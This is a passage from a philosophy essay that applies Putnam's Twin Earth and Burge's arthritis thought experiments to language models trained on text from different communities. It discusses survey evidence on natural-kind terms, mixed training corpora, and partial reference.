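But the argument works only if the hidden difference between the two liquids affects what the word "water" applies to. Jadeite and nephrite also differ in composition, yet both are jade. If "water" works the same way, travellers from Earth should report that Twin Earth has a second kind of water.

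*Externalism without Essentialism* argues that an externalist needs essentialism, roughly the view that a kind has an underlying nature that makes its members what they are, to support Putnam's judgement. It also argues that essentialism is untenable because scientists don't classify things that way.

An externalist could reply that how people used a word may be enough to exclude a look-alike. Long before modern chemistry, assayers rejected fool's gold however much it looked like gold, so "gold" already required more than the right appearance. It is less clear that "water" required more, since nobody had to watch out for false water. That depends on how people used the word, and what people say about cases like Putnam's is one source of evidence.

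### What people say about the Twin Earth liquid

In a 2018 study, the philosopher Pam Corcoran put these cases to people outside philosophy and asked how much they agreed with statements such as "The liquid is water". The average rating fell near the middle of the scale, mostly because people split into two camps.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, used Corcoran's stories but added another possible answer. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read about a liquid, metal or animal that lacked the inner make-up of water, gold or tigers. In half of the stories it had the right outward properties, as XYZ does, and in the other half it didn't. For the liquid, participants chose between three answers: that it was water, that it wasn't, or that there was a sense in which it was water but "ultimately"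 also a sense in which it was "not truly water at all".

| Story | Both senses (%) | Is one (%) | Is not one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like water | 54 | 21 | 25 |
| Looks like gold | 68 | 6 | 26 |
| Looks like a tiger | 42 | 21 | 37 |
| Doesn't look like water | 15 | 4 | 81 |

Only a quarter gave Putnam's answer about the liquid that looks like water. But 79 per cent chose an answer implying that in at least one sense it isn't water, and 75 per cent chose one implying that in at least one sense it is. Only 134 people read either water story, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

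People who find the question difficult may choose the answer that the liquid is water in one sense but not in another. Tobia and colleagues consider whether participants meant that the liquid is water only loosely speaking, or that it is a borderline case. Someone asked about a man of 5 feet 11 inches might similarly agree that he is tall in one sense but not in another, though "tall" doesn't have two meanings. Tobia and colleagues suggest testing this by asking people that question.

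Their second experiment avoided the forced choice by asking 182 new participants to rate their agreement with each half of the answer separately, from 1 to 7. When the thing had the right outward properties, the average was 4.7 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.4 for "there's a sense in which it isn't truly", both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

They also tested whether the setting matters. Of 456 people, some read that a university had to provide students with water for a science test, some read that a town banned people from making pools of water at home without approval, and some read neither (with similar rules for gold and tigers). People were more willing to count the look-alike as the real thing under the town's rule than under the university's, though the setting explained only about 4 per cent of the variation. The researchers found a similar effect with genetically modified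 salmon among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so the effect isn't just a result of careless reading.

A later experiment, reported in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), had a different result. It presented 600 participants with samples that looked like a familiar kind but differed in deep structure, and used three types of questions. The results fitted Putnam's view that underlying nature is the only criterion, not the view that words like "water" have two extensions. Since the question types varied, the earlier result may depend partly on how researchers phrase the options, and the "in a sense" wording is an obvious possible cause.

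*Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) describes three experiments with a result that fits neither of these. Participants gave weight to both appearance and underlying nature. The more a new sample resembled the familiar ones, the more they counted it as a member of the kind.

Answers also vary between countries. Machery, Olivola and colleagues (2023), in *Is Identity Essentialism a Fundamental Feature of Human Cognition?*, report three studies with 1,723 participants, the first in ten countries. In one story, a substance looks, smells and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical structure. According to the summary by Mazzuca and colleagues, Indonesian and Indian participants were less inclined than Americans to judge the substance by its structure. But they were more inclined than Americans to judge by underlying nature in a story where lemons came to resemble oranges after an explosion,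 so the difference isn't simply that some cultures care more about hidden natures.

More educated participants relied more on underlying nature, especially in the water story. This complicates the base case, in which both corpora predate modern chemistry. If schooling leads people to judge by structure, the people who wrote those texts may have been less inclined to do so than people today, and the models would have learned their words from those writers. Putnam could answer that education helps people see what the word meant all along. We can't determine from the survey results alone which explanation is right.

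Some philosophers deny that surveys matter to this question. According to Tobia and colleagues, Max Deutsch thinks ordinary people's intuitions aren't relevant to what words mean. They also quote Daniel Korman, who writes of people without the Twin Earth intuition that "it is hard to know what to do with such people".

Korman's attitude is reasonable towards someone who has misunderstood the story, as some participants evidently did. It is less reasonable if many careful readers disagree with Putnam, because on Putnam's own account what "water" applies to depends partly on the community that uses the word. Putnam could say that chemists' opinions count for more than ordinary speakers', because ordinary speakers rely on experts. Mazzuca and colleagues found that chemists are somewhat stricter about what counts as water, but they asked about liquids such as river water and tea, not about XYZ.

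### What the two models' words refer to if people are divided

The answers may be divided because "water" can be used in two ways. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue that words for natural kinds sometimes refer through their causal history and sometimes through a description, depending on the conversation. Tobia and colleagues compare this to "book", which can mean a physical object or the work printed in it.

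Suppose that they are right, that models' words refer, and that both models say "There is water in this glass" about a glass of XYZ.

| What "water" goes by | Earth model | Twin Earth model |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying make-up | false | true |
| Appearance and use | true | true |

If the prompt determines which row applies, the same row applies to both models when they get the same prompt. Both would be right when asked about a town's rule on swimming pools, but only the Twin Earth model would be right when asked to supply a chemistry class. One kind of conversation in which their words refer to different things is enough for the externalist, who claims only that duplicates can differ in this way.

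The models' words also differ in meaning if things can count as "water" to different degrees. The familiar samples on Earth are H2O, so XYZ would be a poorer example of what the Earth model calls "water" than H2O is. For the Twin Earth model, H2O would be the poorer example. The two words would apply to largely the same things, but not to the same degree.

In the first experiment by Tobia and colleagues, 21 per cent of those who read that story said that XYZ is simply water. The difference in meaning disappears only if they are right, because both models' "water" would then refer to the same broad kind.

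Even then, the models could differ in what their names refer to. Books printed before 1780 mention George III. If names in a model's output refer through the history of its text, the Earth model's "George III" refers to the king on Earth and the Twin Earth model's refers to his duplicate. This judgement doesn't depend on chemistry, because the king and his duplicate are different people however alike they are. But few internalists would object to it, because it concerns a particular person. Putnam's example was important because it extended the point from names of particular things to general words like "water", and the surveys make that extension less certain.

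## Can two communities with the same environment give the same word different contents?

People disagree about whether XYZ is water, so an argument that starts from a look-alike liquid rests on a disputed judgement. Tyler Burge, who helped extend Putnam's conclusion from words to thoughts, avoided relying on that judgement in *Individualism and the mental* (1979) by keeping the physical world the same and changing only how other people use a word.

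### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge describes a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He then develops a pain in his thigh and tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread there. The doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

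Burge then imagines the man living the same life in a different community. He has the same body, diseases and aches, and he hears and says the same words until he speaks to the doctor. But doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople there use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this wider group "tharthritis".

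Burge argues that in that community the man has no beliefs about arthritis. No word he knows means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a true belief about tharthritis, whereas at home the same words express a false belief about arthritis. His inner history is the same in both communities, so it alone doesn't determine what he believes.

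This doesn't depend on the doctor's correction. Burge says we could have supposed that the man dropped dead as soon as he mentioned his fear.

Unlike Oscar and Twin Oscar, Burge's man and his counterpart can be exact physical duplicates, because the same substances and diseases exist in both communities. Burge's case also doesn't depend on whether ordinary people classify things by their hidden structure, because the two communities differ only in which conditions doctors apply a word to.

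The word needn't name a natural kind either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge thought he could have used a word for an artefact, a colour, a social role or a historical style. Suppose a woman thinks any large bank loan is a mortgage, and says she took out a mortgage to buy a car. She is wrong because of how bankers in her community use the word, not because of anything a laboratory could detect. She would be right in a community where bankers used "mortgage" for any large loan.

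Putnam's example of elms and beeches had already given experts a role. But elms differ from beeches whether or not anyone can tell them apart, and his experts know the difference. In Burge's example, the experts' own use of the word varies.

### Two models trained on lay text

A version with language models has two countries, North and South, with the same diseases and duplicate inhabitants. Northern doctors use "arthritis" only for inflamed joints, and southern doctors use it for tharthritis. Engineers in each country train a model on letters by people there who have never discussed the word with a doctor or looked it up. The writers complain about stiff fingers and aching knees, and a few say their arthritis has reached a thigh. If the two sets of letters match and the engineers control everything else that affects training, the models have the same weights.

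If Burge's verdict carries over to models, their sentences differ in truth as follows.

| Sentence from either model | Northern model | Southern model |
|---|---|---|
| "Arthritis can make your fingers stiff" | true | true |
| "Arthritis can occur in the thigh" | false | true |
| "Arthritis occurs only in the joints" | true | false |

The two countries' full corpora could not match. Their dictionaries would give different definitions, their medical textbooks would describe different symptoms, and southern health statistics would include more cases. Some lay text would differ too, because only northerners would complain that a doctor refused to call a sore thigh arthritis.

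In the water case, everything written in 1750 could be the same on Earth and Twin Earth. In the arthritis case, the two countries differ in how some people use a word, so their texts differ whenever those people write about the subject. The two models can be duplicates only if the engineers leave such text out of the training data.

A random sample is unlikely to leave it out by luck. Suppose that one document in 100,000 reveals how doctors use the word. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains none of these is

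(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

This probability is about 90 per cent for 10,000 documents but only about 1 in 22,000 for a million. A modern corpus is much larger, so the engineers would have to select the letters on purpose.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a case that requires no selection. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings, and they think a model trained on its text would plausibly learn exactly the same weights as one trained on ours. The two communities' dictionaries can match because the words in the definitions also differ in meaning. In the South, only "arthritis" has a different meaning, so the ordinary words around it reveal the difference.

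### What makes the difference if the ailments are the same?

The Earth and Twin Earth models learned "water" from text by people who drank different liquids, but the northern and southern models learned "arthritis" from text by people with the same aches in the same places. If reference depended only on which things led people to write the text, the northern and southern models would use "arthritis" to refer to the same ailments. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote a principle from Cappelen and Dever that seems to have this result. Under it, a system can denote the dominant causal source of the information it received in training, and that source is the same in both countries.

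The difference therefore has to come from the doctors. If the letter writers rely on doctors as Putnam relied on experts for "elm", then in the North their word "arthritis" applies only to joints, whatever they believe about thighs. A model could inherit this limit from them even though no doctor wrote any of its training text. But this assumes, as the water case did not, that a model takes on the writers' reliance on experts along with their words.

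The assumption matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, some philosophers think Burge's argument covers only concepts that involve deference to other speakers. The man in Burge's story shows that he defers by giving up his claim when the doctor corrects him. We could test the northern model for deference by telling it that arthritis affects only the joints, and it might well reply that the pain must have some other cause. But the southern model would be just as likely to reply that way, and it would be giving up a true claim.

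A model that accepts corrections from everyone isn't deferring to doctors, since it would also accept a stranger's claim that people never get arthritis. Better evidence of deference would be that the model gave more weight to a doctor's correction than to a stranger's. A model trained only on lay letters may have learned to do that from the way people write about their doctors.

### Does the man have a concept of his own?

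Many internalists reply that the man has his own concept and uses the wrong word for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Tim Crane argues that the man has the same dispositions in both communities and therefore the same concept, tharthritis. His belief about his thigh is true in both places, though at home his words don't express it correctly. Georgalis agrees that the belief is the same but thinks it is about arthritis in both. Kent Bach, as the Internet Encyclopedia reports, takes the man's odd inferences as evidence that he has some notion other than arthritis.

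Burge concedes that a person who incompletely understands a belief also has some other content that more or less captures their understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia concludes that there is then little reason to insist that the man has the belief about arthritis as well. But his response to his doctor is a reason, because he took himself to have been wrong about his thigh. If he had meant tharthritis all along, the doctor would have corrected only his vocabulary, and he could have answered that he still had the disease he was talking about.

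Suppose the northern model repeats the lay error and writes "Arthritis can occur in the thigh". The internalist can say that the model has its own concept, which covers ailments in the thigh, and that it has expressed a truth in the wrong words. This would explain why the southern model is equally likely to write the sentence.

But the man has a settled opinion, whereas the model has learned to continue letters by many people who disagree. If one writer in ten thinks that arthritis can occur in the thigh, a well-trained model will make the error in roughly one letter in ten, and less often when the letter's author clearly thinks of arthritis as a disease of the joints. This makes it hard to identify a single misunderstanding as the model's own concept. The reply is more plausible for a single conversation, where a chatbot may stick to one opinion.

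Internalists have a stronger case in a bilingual version of the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes. Jane learns that the French word "arthrite" names a disease of the joints. She doesn't realise that this is the disease English speakers call "arthritis", which she thinks can occur in the thigh. She calls an ailment in her knee "arthrite" and another in her thigh "arthritis". If a French doctor offers her a cure for "arthrite", she will take it and go on looking for a cure for her thigh. The report "Jane believes that she has arthritis" doesn't distinguish her two beliefs, so it can't explain what she does.

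A model trained on French medical books and English lay letters could be in Jane's position. It would use "arthrite" only for the joints but wouldn't limit "arthritis" in that way. To predict what it will write, we need to know how it uses each word, and knowing that both words refer to the same disease doesn't help. An externalist can accept this, since Burge's claim is about what the man believes, not how best to predict him.

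### Does reading the medical texts complete a model's understanding?

A model that had also read northern medical texts could correct Burge's man. It would no longer have a duplicate in the South, because southern medical texts are different. It might still understand "arthritis" only partly, since a model can define a word correctly and still misuse it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts and measured how often a model that had defined a concept correctly then answered questions about it wrongly. The rates were high for all seven, though newer models may do better.

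On Burge's view, a model that recited the definition of arthritis and then diagnosed it in a thigh could still be writing about arthritis, just as the man in Burge's example has beliefs about arthritis despite his mistake. On a conceptual role theory, the model's word "arthritis" would mean something slightly different from a doctor's. The model's lack of joints seems less important, because a doctor who has never had a stiff finger can understand the word.

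Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested what models do with a text when they lack the definition that its community relies on. In one of their examples, a contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, and the question is whether the distributor must report a similar name that isn't on the list. The same clause could appear in a contract with a broader definition, where the right answer would be different. A model given only the clause would have to treat the two contracts alike. This is close to Burge's story, with the contract's drafters in place of the doctors.

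In their most controlled test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked multiple-choice questions without giving the definitions.

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong answers (%) | GPT-6 Astra, wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new local meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Word in its usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

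Models made more mistakes with familiar words than with words they had never seen, which fits the idea that they fall back on the usual meaning. Supplying the real definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from about 70 to 97 per cent. When the model wrote its own explanation before answering, accuracy rose only to 71 per cent, because the explanations fixed 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones. Burge's man would have the same difficulty if he tried to learn what "arthritis" means by examining his own idea of it.

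The answer keys came from a model, which is a weakness. Two other models checked the keys for 20 questions of each type, and both agreed with 18 for the invented vocabularies but only 13 for real contracts. The real definition fixed only about half of the errors on contracts.

DeepSeek's stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors on redefined common words. The northern and southern models would be equally confident in the sentence "Arthritis can occur in the thigh," which would be true in only one country, so no measure of confidence could show which model was wrong.

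### Which community does a model belong to?

Real models learn from text written by many communities. Mandelkern and Linzen say in a footnote that models may therefore belong to many speech communities. They link this to the problem of ambiguous words such as "kiwi", whose sense is usually clear from the surrounding text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "There is something in the boot", which is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. They argue that only the speaker's intention can determine which variety of English she is speaking, and that models have no such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen could answer that a model that has just written about a motorway and two suitcases is using the British word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such clues only help readers attribute what they call "ersatz meaning" to the output.

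A model trained on a community's text may still not understand how that community speaks. In *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,607 multiple-choice questions about local expressions in five Chinese-speaking regions and tested 11 models on them. Some questions had several correct options, and a model had to choose all of them and no others.

| Region | Average of 11 models (%) | Best model (%) | People (%) |
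|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| Mainland China | 58.1 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
| Malaysia | 54.2 | 73.6 | 78.1 |
| Hong Kong | 39.4 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| Singapore | 31.5 | 57.7 | 79.5 |

The best model scored within five points of people everywhere except Singapore, where it was almost 22 points behind. The questions covered slang, idioms and politeness as well as words whose meaning varies between regions, so they measure local knowledge in general. A low score also wouldn't show that a model is outside the Singaporean community, since the man in Burge's example misunderstands the word "arthritis" and still belongs to his community.

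Context can settle what "boot" means, but not what "arthritis" means for a model trained on lay letters from both North and South, because nothing near the word shows which country's doctors the writer relied on. How people use the model after training might settle it. If a northern hospital used the model as a chatbot, told it to follow northern usage and corrected its mistakes, we would have some reason to count the model as a member of the northern community. Burge's man belongs to his community in much the same way, by accepting his doctor's correction. Without something like this, there may be no fact about whether the model's "arthritis" covers ailments of the thigh.

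## What does "water" mean in a model trained on text from both planets?

Suppose engineers collect 70 documents from Earth for every 30 from Twin Earth, shuffle them so that the model doesn't read one planet's text after the other's, and train a single model on the mix.

The word "water" in this model's output might refer to either liquid, or it might have two senses distinguished by context. It might also refer only to H2O because most of the training text came from Earth, refer partly to each liquid, or refer to nothing. English words with similarly mixed histories don't all work the same way.

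### Elk and jade

In Europe, "elk" means the animal that North Americans call a moose, while in North America it means the wapiti, a smaller deer. Any large English corpus contains text by both Europeans and North Americans. "The elk is the largest living deer" is true if a Swede writes it and false if someone in Colorado does. The word has two senses, and the writer's community determines which one applies. Mixing the texts in one corpus doesn't make "elk" cover both animals or refer to nothing.

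"Jade" is a single word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Putnam notes that jadeite is a combination of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. The two have the same texture, and he says the Chinese don't recognise a difference. He thinks that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, it would likewise have been correct to speak of two kinds of water.

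Joseph LaPorte disputes the history, according to Levy's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, a 2004 review of LaPorte's book of the same name. On his account, the Chinese word for jade referred only to nephrite for thousands of years. When jadeite arrived, craftsmen who knew nephrite well realised at once that it was a different mineral, but after a period of debate the Chinese extended the word to it. They were in the position of Putnam's travellers on Twin Earth and made the opposite choice. LaPorte concludes that either choice was permissible, and that we could just as well decide that XYZ is water.

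Levy finds the example underdeveloped because it doesn't tell us how much the difference between the minerals matters to the Chinese. If they distinguish the minerals at least sometimes, calling both "jade" may show no more than our calling koalas "bears". *Do we need two notions of natural kind* (2018) also rejects LaPorte's account of the word, arguing that "jade" today names a natural kind, though a common kind and not a scientific one.

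*"Jade" By Any Other Name*, from the American Museum of Natural History, traces the European word to sixteenth-century Spanish conquistadors, who called a Mesoamerican stone "piedra de la yjada", or stone of the loin, because people wore it as a cure for colic. A misprint in a French translation turned this into "jade". By the mid-seventeenth century the American sources had disappeared, and Europeans, who had forgotten the original stone, gave its name to carvings from China. In 1780 a geologist described the traditional Chinese material and called it nephrite. The French chemist Augustin Damour identified jadeite as a separate mineral in 1863, and in 1881 he found that the Mesoamerican stone was jadeite too.

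European writers used the name of one mineral for carvings made of another, without noticing the change. A model trained on European books from before 1863 would have learned "jade" from a corpus that unintentionally mixed texts about the two minerals.

In a corpus from both Earth and Twin Earth, "water" is like "elk" in that two communities each used the word for one thing. Putnam's remark about two kinds of water was about a single community with both liquids, so we can't simply apply it here. But "water" may also be like "jade", because a reader may find nothing in the text to suggest that there are two liquids.

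### Which planet did the text come from?

A model can treat "water" as two senses only if the surrounding words indicate which planet a text came from. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, tells us how strongly they do. If a phrase occurs in a fraction a of Earth documents and a fraction b of Twin Earth documents, then

P(Earth | phrase) = 0.7a / (0.7a + 0.3b)

Suppose that the phrase "sweet water" occurs in 10 per cent of Twin Earth's documents and 1 per cent of Earth's. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, 7 of the 700 from Earth contain it, and so do 30 of the 300 from Twin Earth. Of the 37 documents with the phrase, 7 are from Earth, or about 19 per cent. Dividing the formula through by a gives the same result, 0.7/(0.7 + 3), so only the ratio of b to a matters.

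| How many times likelier the phrase is in Twin Earth text | Chance that the text is from Earth (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96 |
| 1 | 70 |
| 2.33 | 50 |
| 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 2 |

Training gives a model a reason to use such clues, because the best prediction of the next word w after a context c is a weighted average of what the two planets' writers would write:

p(w | c) = P(Earth | c) × p_Earth(w | c) + P(Twin Earth | c) × p_Twin(w | c)

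If Earth's writers follow "sweet water" with "from" 80 per cent of the time and Twin Earth's writers do so 20 per cent of the time, then "from" follows the phrase about 31 per cent of the time in the whole corpus (0.19 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.2). A model that ignored the clue and used the 70/30 split would predict 62 per cent. Training would penalise that prediction and push the weights towards using the clue.

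If each clue in a prompt is only 1 per cent more likely to appear in text from Twin Earth than in text from Earth, and the clues are independent of one another, 86 of them are enough to make Twin Earth the more likely source. About 550 would make it 99 per cent likely. Given a long prompt, a model could therefore assign a probability close to 1 to one planet as the source, even if no single sentence were strong evidence.

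These clues need not have anything to do with the liquid. Twin Earth's writers might just spell "colour" differently. A similar clue can help with "elk", since the spelling "colour" makes a European author more likely, and Europeans use "elk" for the moose. But evidence about who wrote a text doesn't always show that a word has another sense. "Wee" makes a text more likely to be Scottish, but "water" means the same in Scotland as in England. The calculation can sort text by planet, but concluding that "water" has two senses also requires Putnam's judgement about the two liquids.

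### When the two sets of text are alike

If every phrase is exactly as common in one planet's texts as in the other's, then a always equals b, and the probability stays at 70 per cent however long the prompt is. Even "I live on Earth" doesn't change it, because people on Twin Earth call their own planet "Earth".

The two sets of probabilities in the weighted average are now identical, so the average equals both, whatever the proportions. The best predictions for the mixed corpus are therefore also the best for either planet's text alone.

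The result is stronger if the authors on the two planets are exact duplicates. Every book on Earth then has a word-for-word counterpart on Twin Earth. The engineers put one copy of each book into the corpus, taking 70 per cent from Earth's libraries and 30 per cent from Twin Earth's. The file has the same tokens in the same order as one taken entirely from Earth. If the engineers also control everything else that affects training, the mixed model has the same weights as the Earth model and the Twin Earth model.

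The mixed model would have the same weights if its training text had been split 50/50 or 10/90 between Earth and Twin Earth instead of 70/30. So the weights contain no information about the split, and nothing inside the model distinguishes one sense of "water" from another. If the word is ambiguous in the model's output, that is only because of where the books came from, which an engineer could learn from the libraries' delivery records.

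The 70 per cent figure is the share of documents that come from Earth. If we pull an anonymous page from the corpus, its author lived on one planet or the other, and we can be 70 per cent confident that it was Earth. A new sentence from the model has no author on either planet, so there is no fact about its author's planet for us to be uncertain about. The 70 per cent figure therefore doesn't give the probability that "water" in the model's output refers to H2O.

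### What models do with ambiguous words

Evidence about real models comes from words like "kiwi", whose senses appear in very different sentences. Mandelkern and Linzen think we can often tell which sense a model is using, and they offer a method for each level of access. With access to the activations, we can see which cluster an occurrence falls into, as in the BERT research mentioned earlier. With only the next-word probabilities, we can check whether the names of other birds have become more probable, as Mandelkern and Linzen expect when "kiwi" means the bird. With only the text, we can read the surrounding sentences.

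They also cite a 2021 study by Garí Soler and Apidianaki. According to its title, BERT can reveal how many senses a word has and how easily its uses divide into them. These results broadly support the calculation above. When different senses appear in different contexts, distinguishing them helps a model predict text, and the model's activations do differ between senses.

But the clusters follow differences in context, which may not be differences in reference. Activations for "water" might fall into one cluster for cooking and another for plumbing, although the word refers to the same liquid in both. Activations for "jade" might fall into separate clusters for jadeite and nephrite in a craftsman's remarks about which stones are harder to carve, but the two stones would share a cluster in poems about green bracelets.

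The method that relies on neighbouring words has a further problem when the sources contradict each other. Suppose the engineers use modern text, and 70 per cent of the documents that give water's composition give it as H2O and the rest as XYZ. If the prompt doesn't indicate the planet, a well-trained model that samples its answers according to their probabilities will output "Water is H2O" about 70 per cent of the time and "Water is XYZ" about 30 per cent of the time. If "water" takes the sense that fits the rest of its sentence, both answers are true, each in its own sense, and the model can never be wrong about what water is.

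It is too generous to give a word whichever sense makes the claim true. We wouldn't excuse an American who said that the elk is the largest living deer just because that is true of moose, which are called elk in Europe. The evidence for which sense is meant has to come from something other than the claim we are checking, such as an earlier mention of Sweden.

A model that always gives its most likely answer will say water is H2O every time, even though three in ten of its training documents describe water as something else. The models that Wu and Xiao tested seemed to fall back on the usual meanings of familiar words in much the same way.

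### What the word refers to

The possible verdicts on the mixed model imply different truth values for its sentences. In the table, "neither" means neither true nor false.

| What "water" refers to | "There is water in this glass", said of H2O | The same, said of XYZ | "Water quenches thirst" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either liquid | true | true | true |
| H2O, because it is the majority source | true | false | true |
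| One of two senses, where the context points to Twin Earth | false | true | true |
| Partly H2O and partly XYZ | neither | neither | true |
| Nothing | neither | neither | neither |

If the model's "water" refers to either liquid, the model is like a speaker from a planet with both, where Putnam would accept two kinds of water. This view makes the model right more often than any rival view does. But no author in the corpus used the word so broadly. If Putnam is right about the authors, those on Earth would have denied that XYZ was water once they learned what it was, and those on Twin Earth would have denied that H2O was. A model that inherits their words shouldn't end up using them in a way that all the authors would reject.

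The case for the majority source comes from Evans's theory of names. The encyclopedia entry *Evans, Gareth (1946–1980)* explains that, on this theory, a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. For example, a newspaper's file on "John Smith" might mix 70 cuttings about a baker with 30 about a sailor. A reporter who thinks they are one man writes that John Smith baked for the king and once sailed to Chile. On Evans's view, the name in this article refers to the baker, and the claim about Chile is false.

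This is convincing if only two cuttings are about the sailor, but much less so if the split is 51 to 49. Which planet has the majority also depends on what we count. If Twin Earth's documents make up 30 per cent of the total but are three times as long as Earth's, they contain 56 per cent of the words. Evans spoke of information, which is a different measure because repeating "water is wet" a thousand times adds no information. And if a bare majority is enough, replacing a few books with identical copies from the other planet could change what the model's "water" refers to from H2O to XYZ.

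According to Schloeder's *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, Kripke allowed that the sample people used in naming gold might have contained a little fool's gold. Similarly, if one book in a million came from Twin Earth and the rest came from Earth, the model's "water" would still refer to H2O. But if thirty per cent of the text came from Twin Earth, that would be too much to ignore. Kripke said that if a sample turned out to be more seriously mixed, we might declare that there are two kinds of gold, or we might drop the word.

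Some of Kripke's successors would say that a word with such a mixed sample never referred to anything. Schloeder describes one theory, from the philosophers Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, in which people who name a kind assume that their samples share an inner make-up. If that assumption is false, as it is for the samples behind the mixed model's "water", the word fails to refer, although people may go on using it.

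A jeweller who says "this bracelet is jade" seems to be telling the truth whether the bracelet is jadeite or nephrite. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, ask whether "jade" has no meaning, because its users wrongly assume it is one mineral, or names a category that includes both. They suggest that such puzzles come from asking which general concept a person has. In a simulated world, researchers could instead record only what caused each individual's representation. For the mixed model, this would mean listing which documents came from which planet. The list would be complete, but it wouldn't tell us whether the model's statement about the glass was true.

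The conclusion that "water" refers to nothing is odder for the mixed model than the same conclusion is for "jade", because none of the writers of the training text made a mistake. Each planet's writers used "water" for a single substance, and the word referred to it. The problem arose only when engineers combined the texts, and it seems excessive that this alone should stop the model's sentence "water quenches thirst" from being true.

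Partial reference avoids this result. Hartry Field proposed the idea in 1973 for the word "mass" in Newton's physics. Modern physicists distinguish proper mass, which is the same at any speed, from relativistic mass, which grows as an object moves faster. At a tenth of the speed of light they differ by about half a per cent, and Newton had no reason to distinguish them. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Newtonian "mass" "partially refers to both" and does not determinately refer to either.

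Schloeder gives the rule that a simple sentence using a word that partially refers to two things is true only if it is true of both. This lets Field count many of Newton's statements as true without choosing between two masses that Newton never told apart. He couldn't count them as true if "mass" had referred to nothing. The mixed model's "water quenches thirst" is true by this rule because both liquids quench thirst. "Water is H2O" is neither true nor false because it is true of only one of them.

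Schloeder thinks that partial reference still settles too much, and he argues from the discovery of isotopes. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances, which differed in weight but could not be separated by any chemical test. One of them, radium G, occupied the same place as lead but had an atomic weight of 206.0, compared with the standard 207.1 for lead. Chemists could have called radium G a form of lead, called it a different element, or stopped using "lead" as the name of an element. For about a decade they spoke both of isotopes of one element and of several isotopic elements, and Schloeder finds no sign that anyone argued over what "lead" had really meant.

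He concludes that the old meaning left every option open. If "lead" had partially referred to each isotope, "radium G is lead" would have been neither true nor false. Schloeder thinks chemists ought to respect that indeterminacy as a fact, and that it would favour dropping the word. But that follows only if an indeterminate word is unfit for science, an assumption he states himself. When physicists found that "mass" covered two quantities, they kept the word and said which one they meant. Chemists who met both H2O and XYZ could do the same. Until they did, a sentence about "water" that was true of only one of the liquids would have no settled truth value.

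When the texts from the two planets are alike, partial reference is the best account of the mixed model, at least when we consider its sentences apart from any conversation. On this account, the model's word "water" refers partially to each liquid. The model is right where both groups of authors would have been right, and a bare majority doesn't decide the remaining cases. This also explains why nothing in the weights could help us choose between the liquids, since the authors used "water" for two different liquids and nothing in their texts distinguishes them.

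When the two planets' texts differ, context can settle what "water" refers to, as it does with "elk". If a prompt makes it 98 per cent likely that the text comes from Twin Earth, the model continues as Twin Earth's writers would, and its next "water" plausibly means what theirs does. At 55 per cent, it would be arbitrary to say that the word has their meaning. The probabilities change smoothly, so there is no exact point at which the word stops referring partly to both liquids and starts referring to one of them.

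The setting of a conversation can also settle what "water" refers to. When engineers sent the Earth model to Twin Earth, its word "water" already referred to H2O, which was a reason to treat its first remarks about a glass of XYZ as mistakes. The mixed model's word wasn't already tied to one of the two liquids. When a Swede asks an English-speaking chatbot how much an elk weighs, we take the answer to be about the animal she asked about. Similarly, if someone on Twin Earth fills a glass and asks the mixed model what is in it, we can take "water" in the reply in the user's sense, which makes the reply true. The same weights could give the same reply to someone on Earth who asked about a glass of H2O, and it would be true there too.

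## Does "water" change its meaning when a model is fine-tuned on the other planet's text?

The mixed model learned from both planets' text at once. Engineers can also finish training the Earth model and then fine-tune it on books from Twin Earth, so its word "water" starts with an Earth history and later gains a Twin Earth one. Philosophers have discussed a similar change in people since the 1980s.

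### A speaker who moves without noticing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes a version of the story in which a government agent carries Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. He wakes up in what seems to be his own bedroom. At first he is wrong when he says there is water in his glass. But he keeps drinking XYZ and talking about it with people who call it "water". Most externalists think that after some years his word refers to XYZ, so the same sentence is true. Philosophers call this slow switching.

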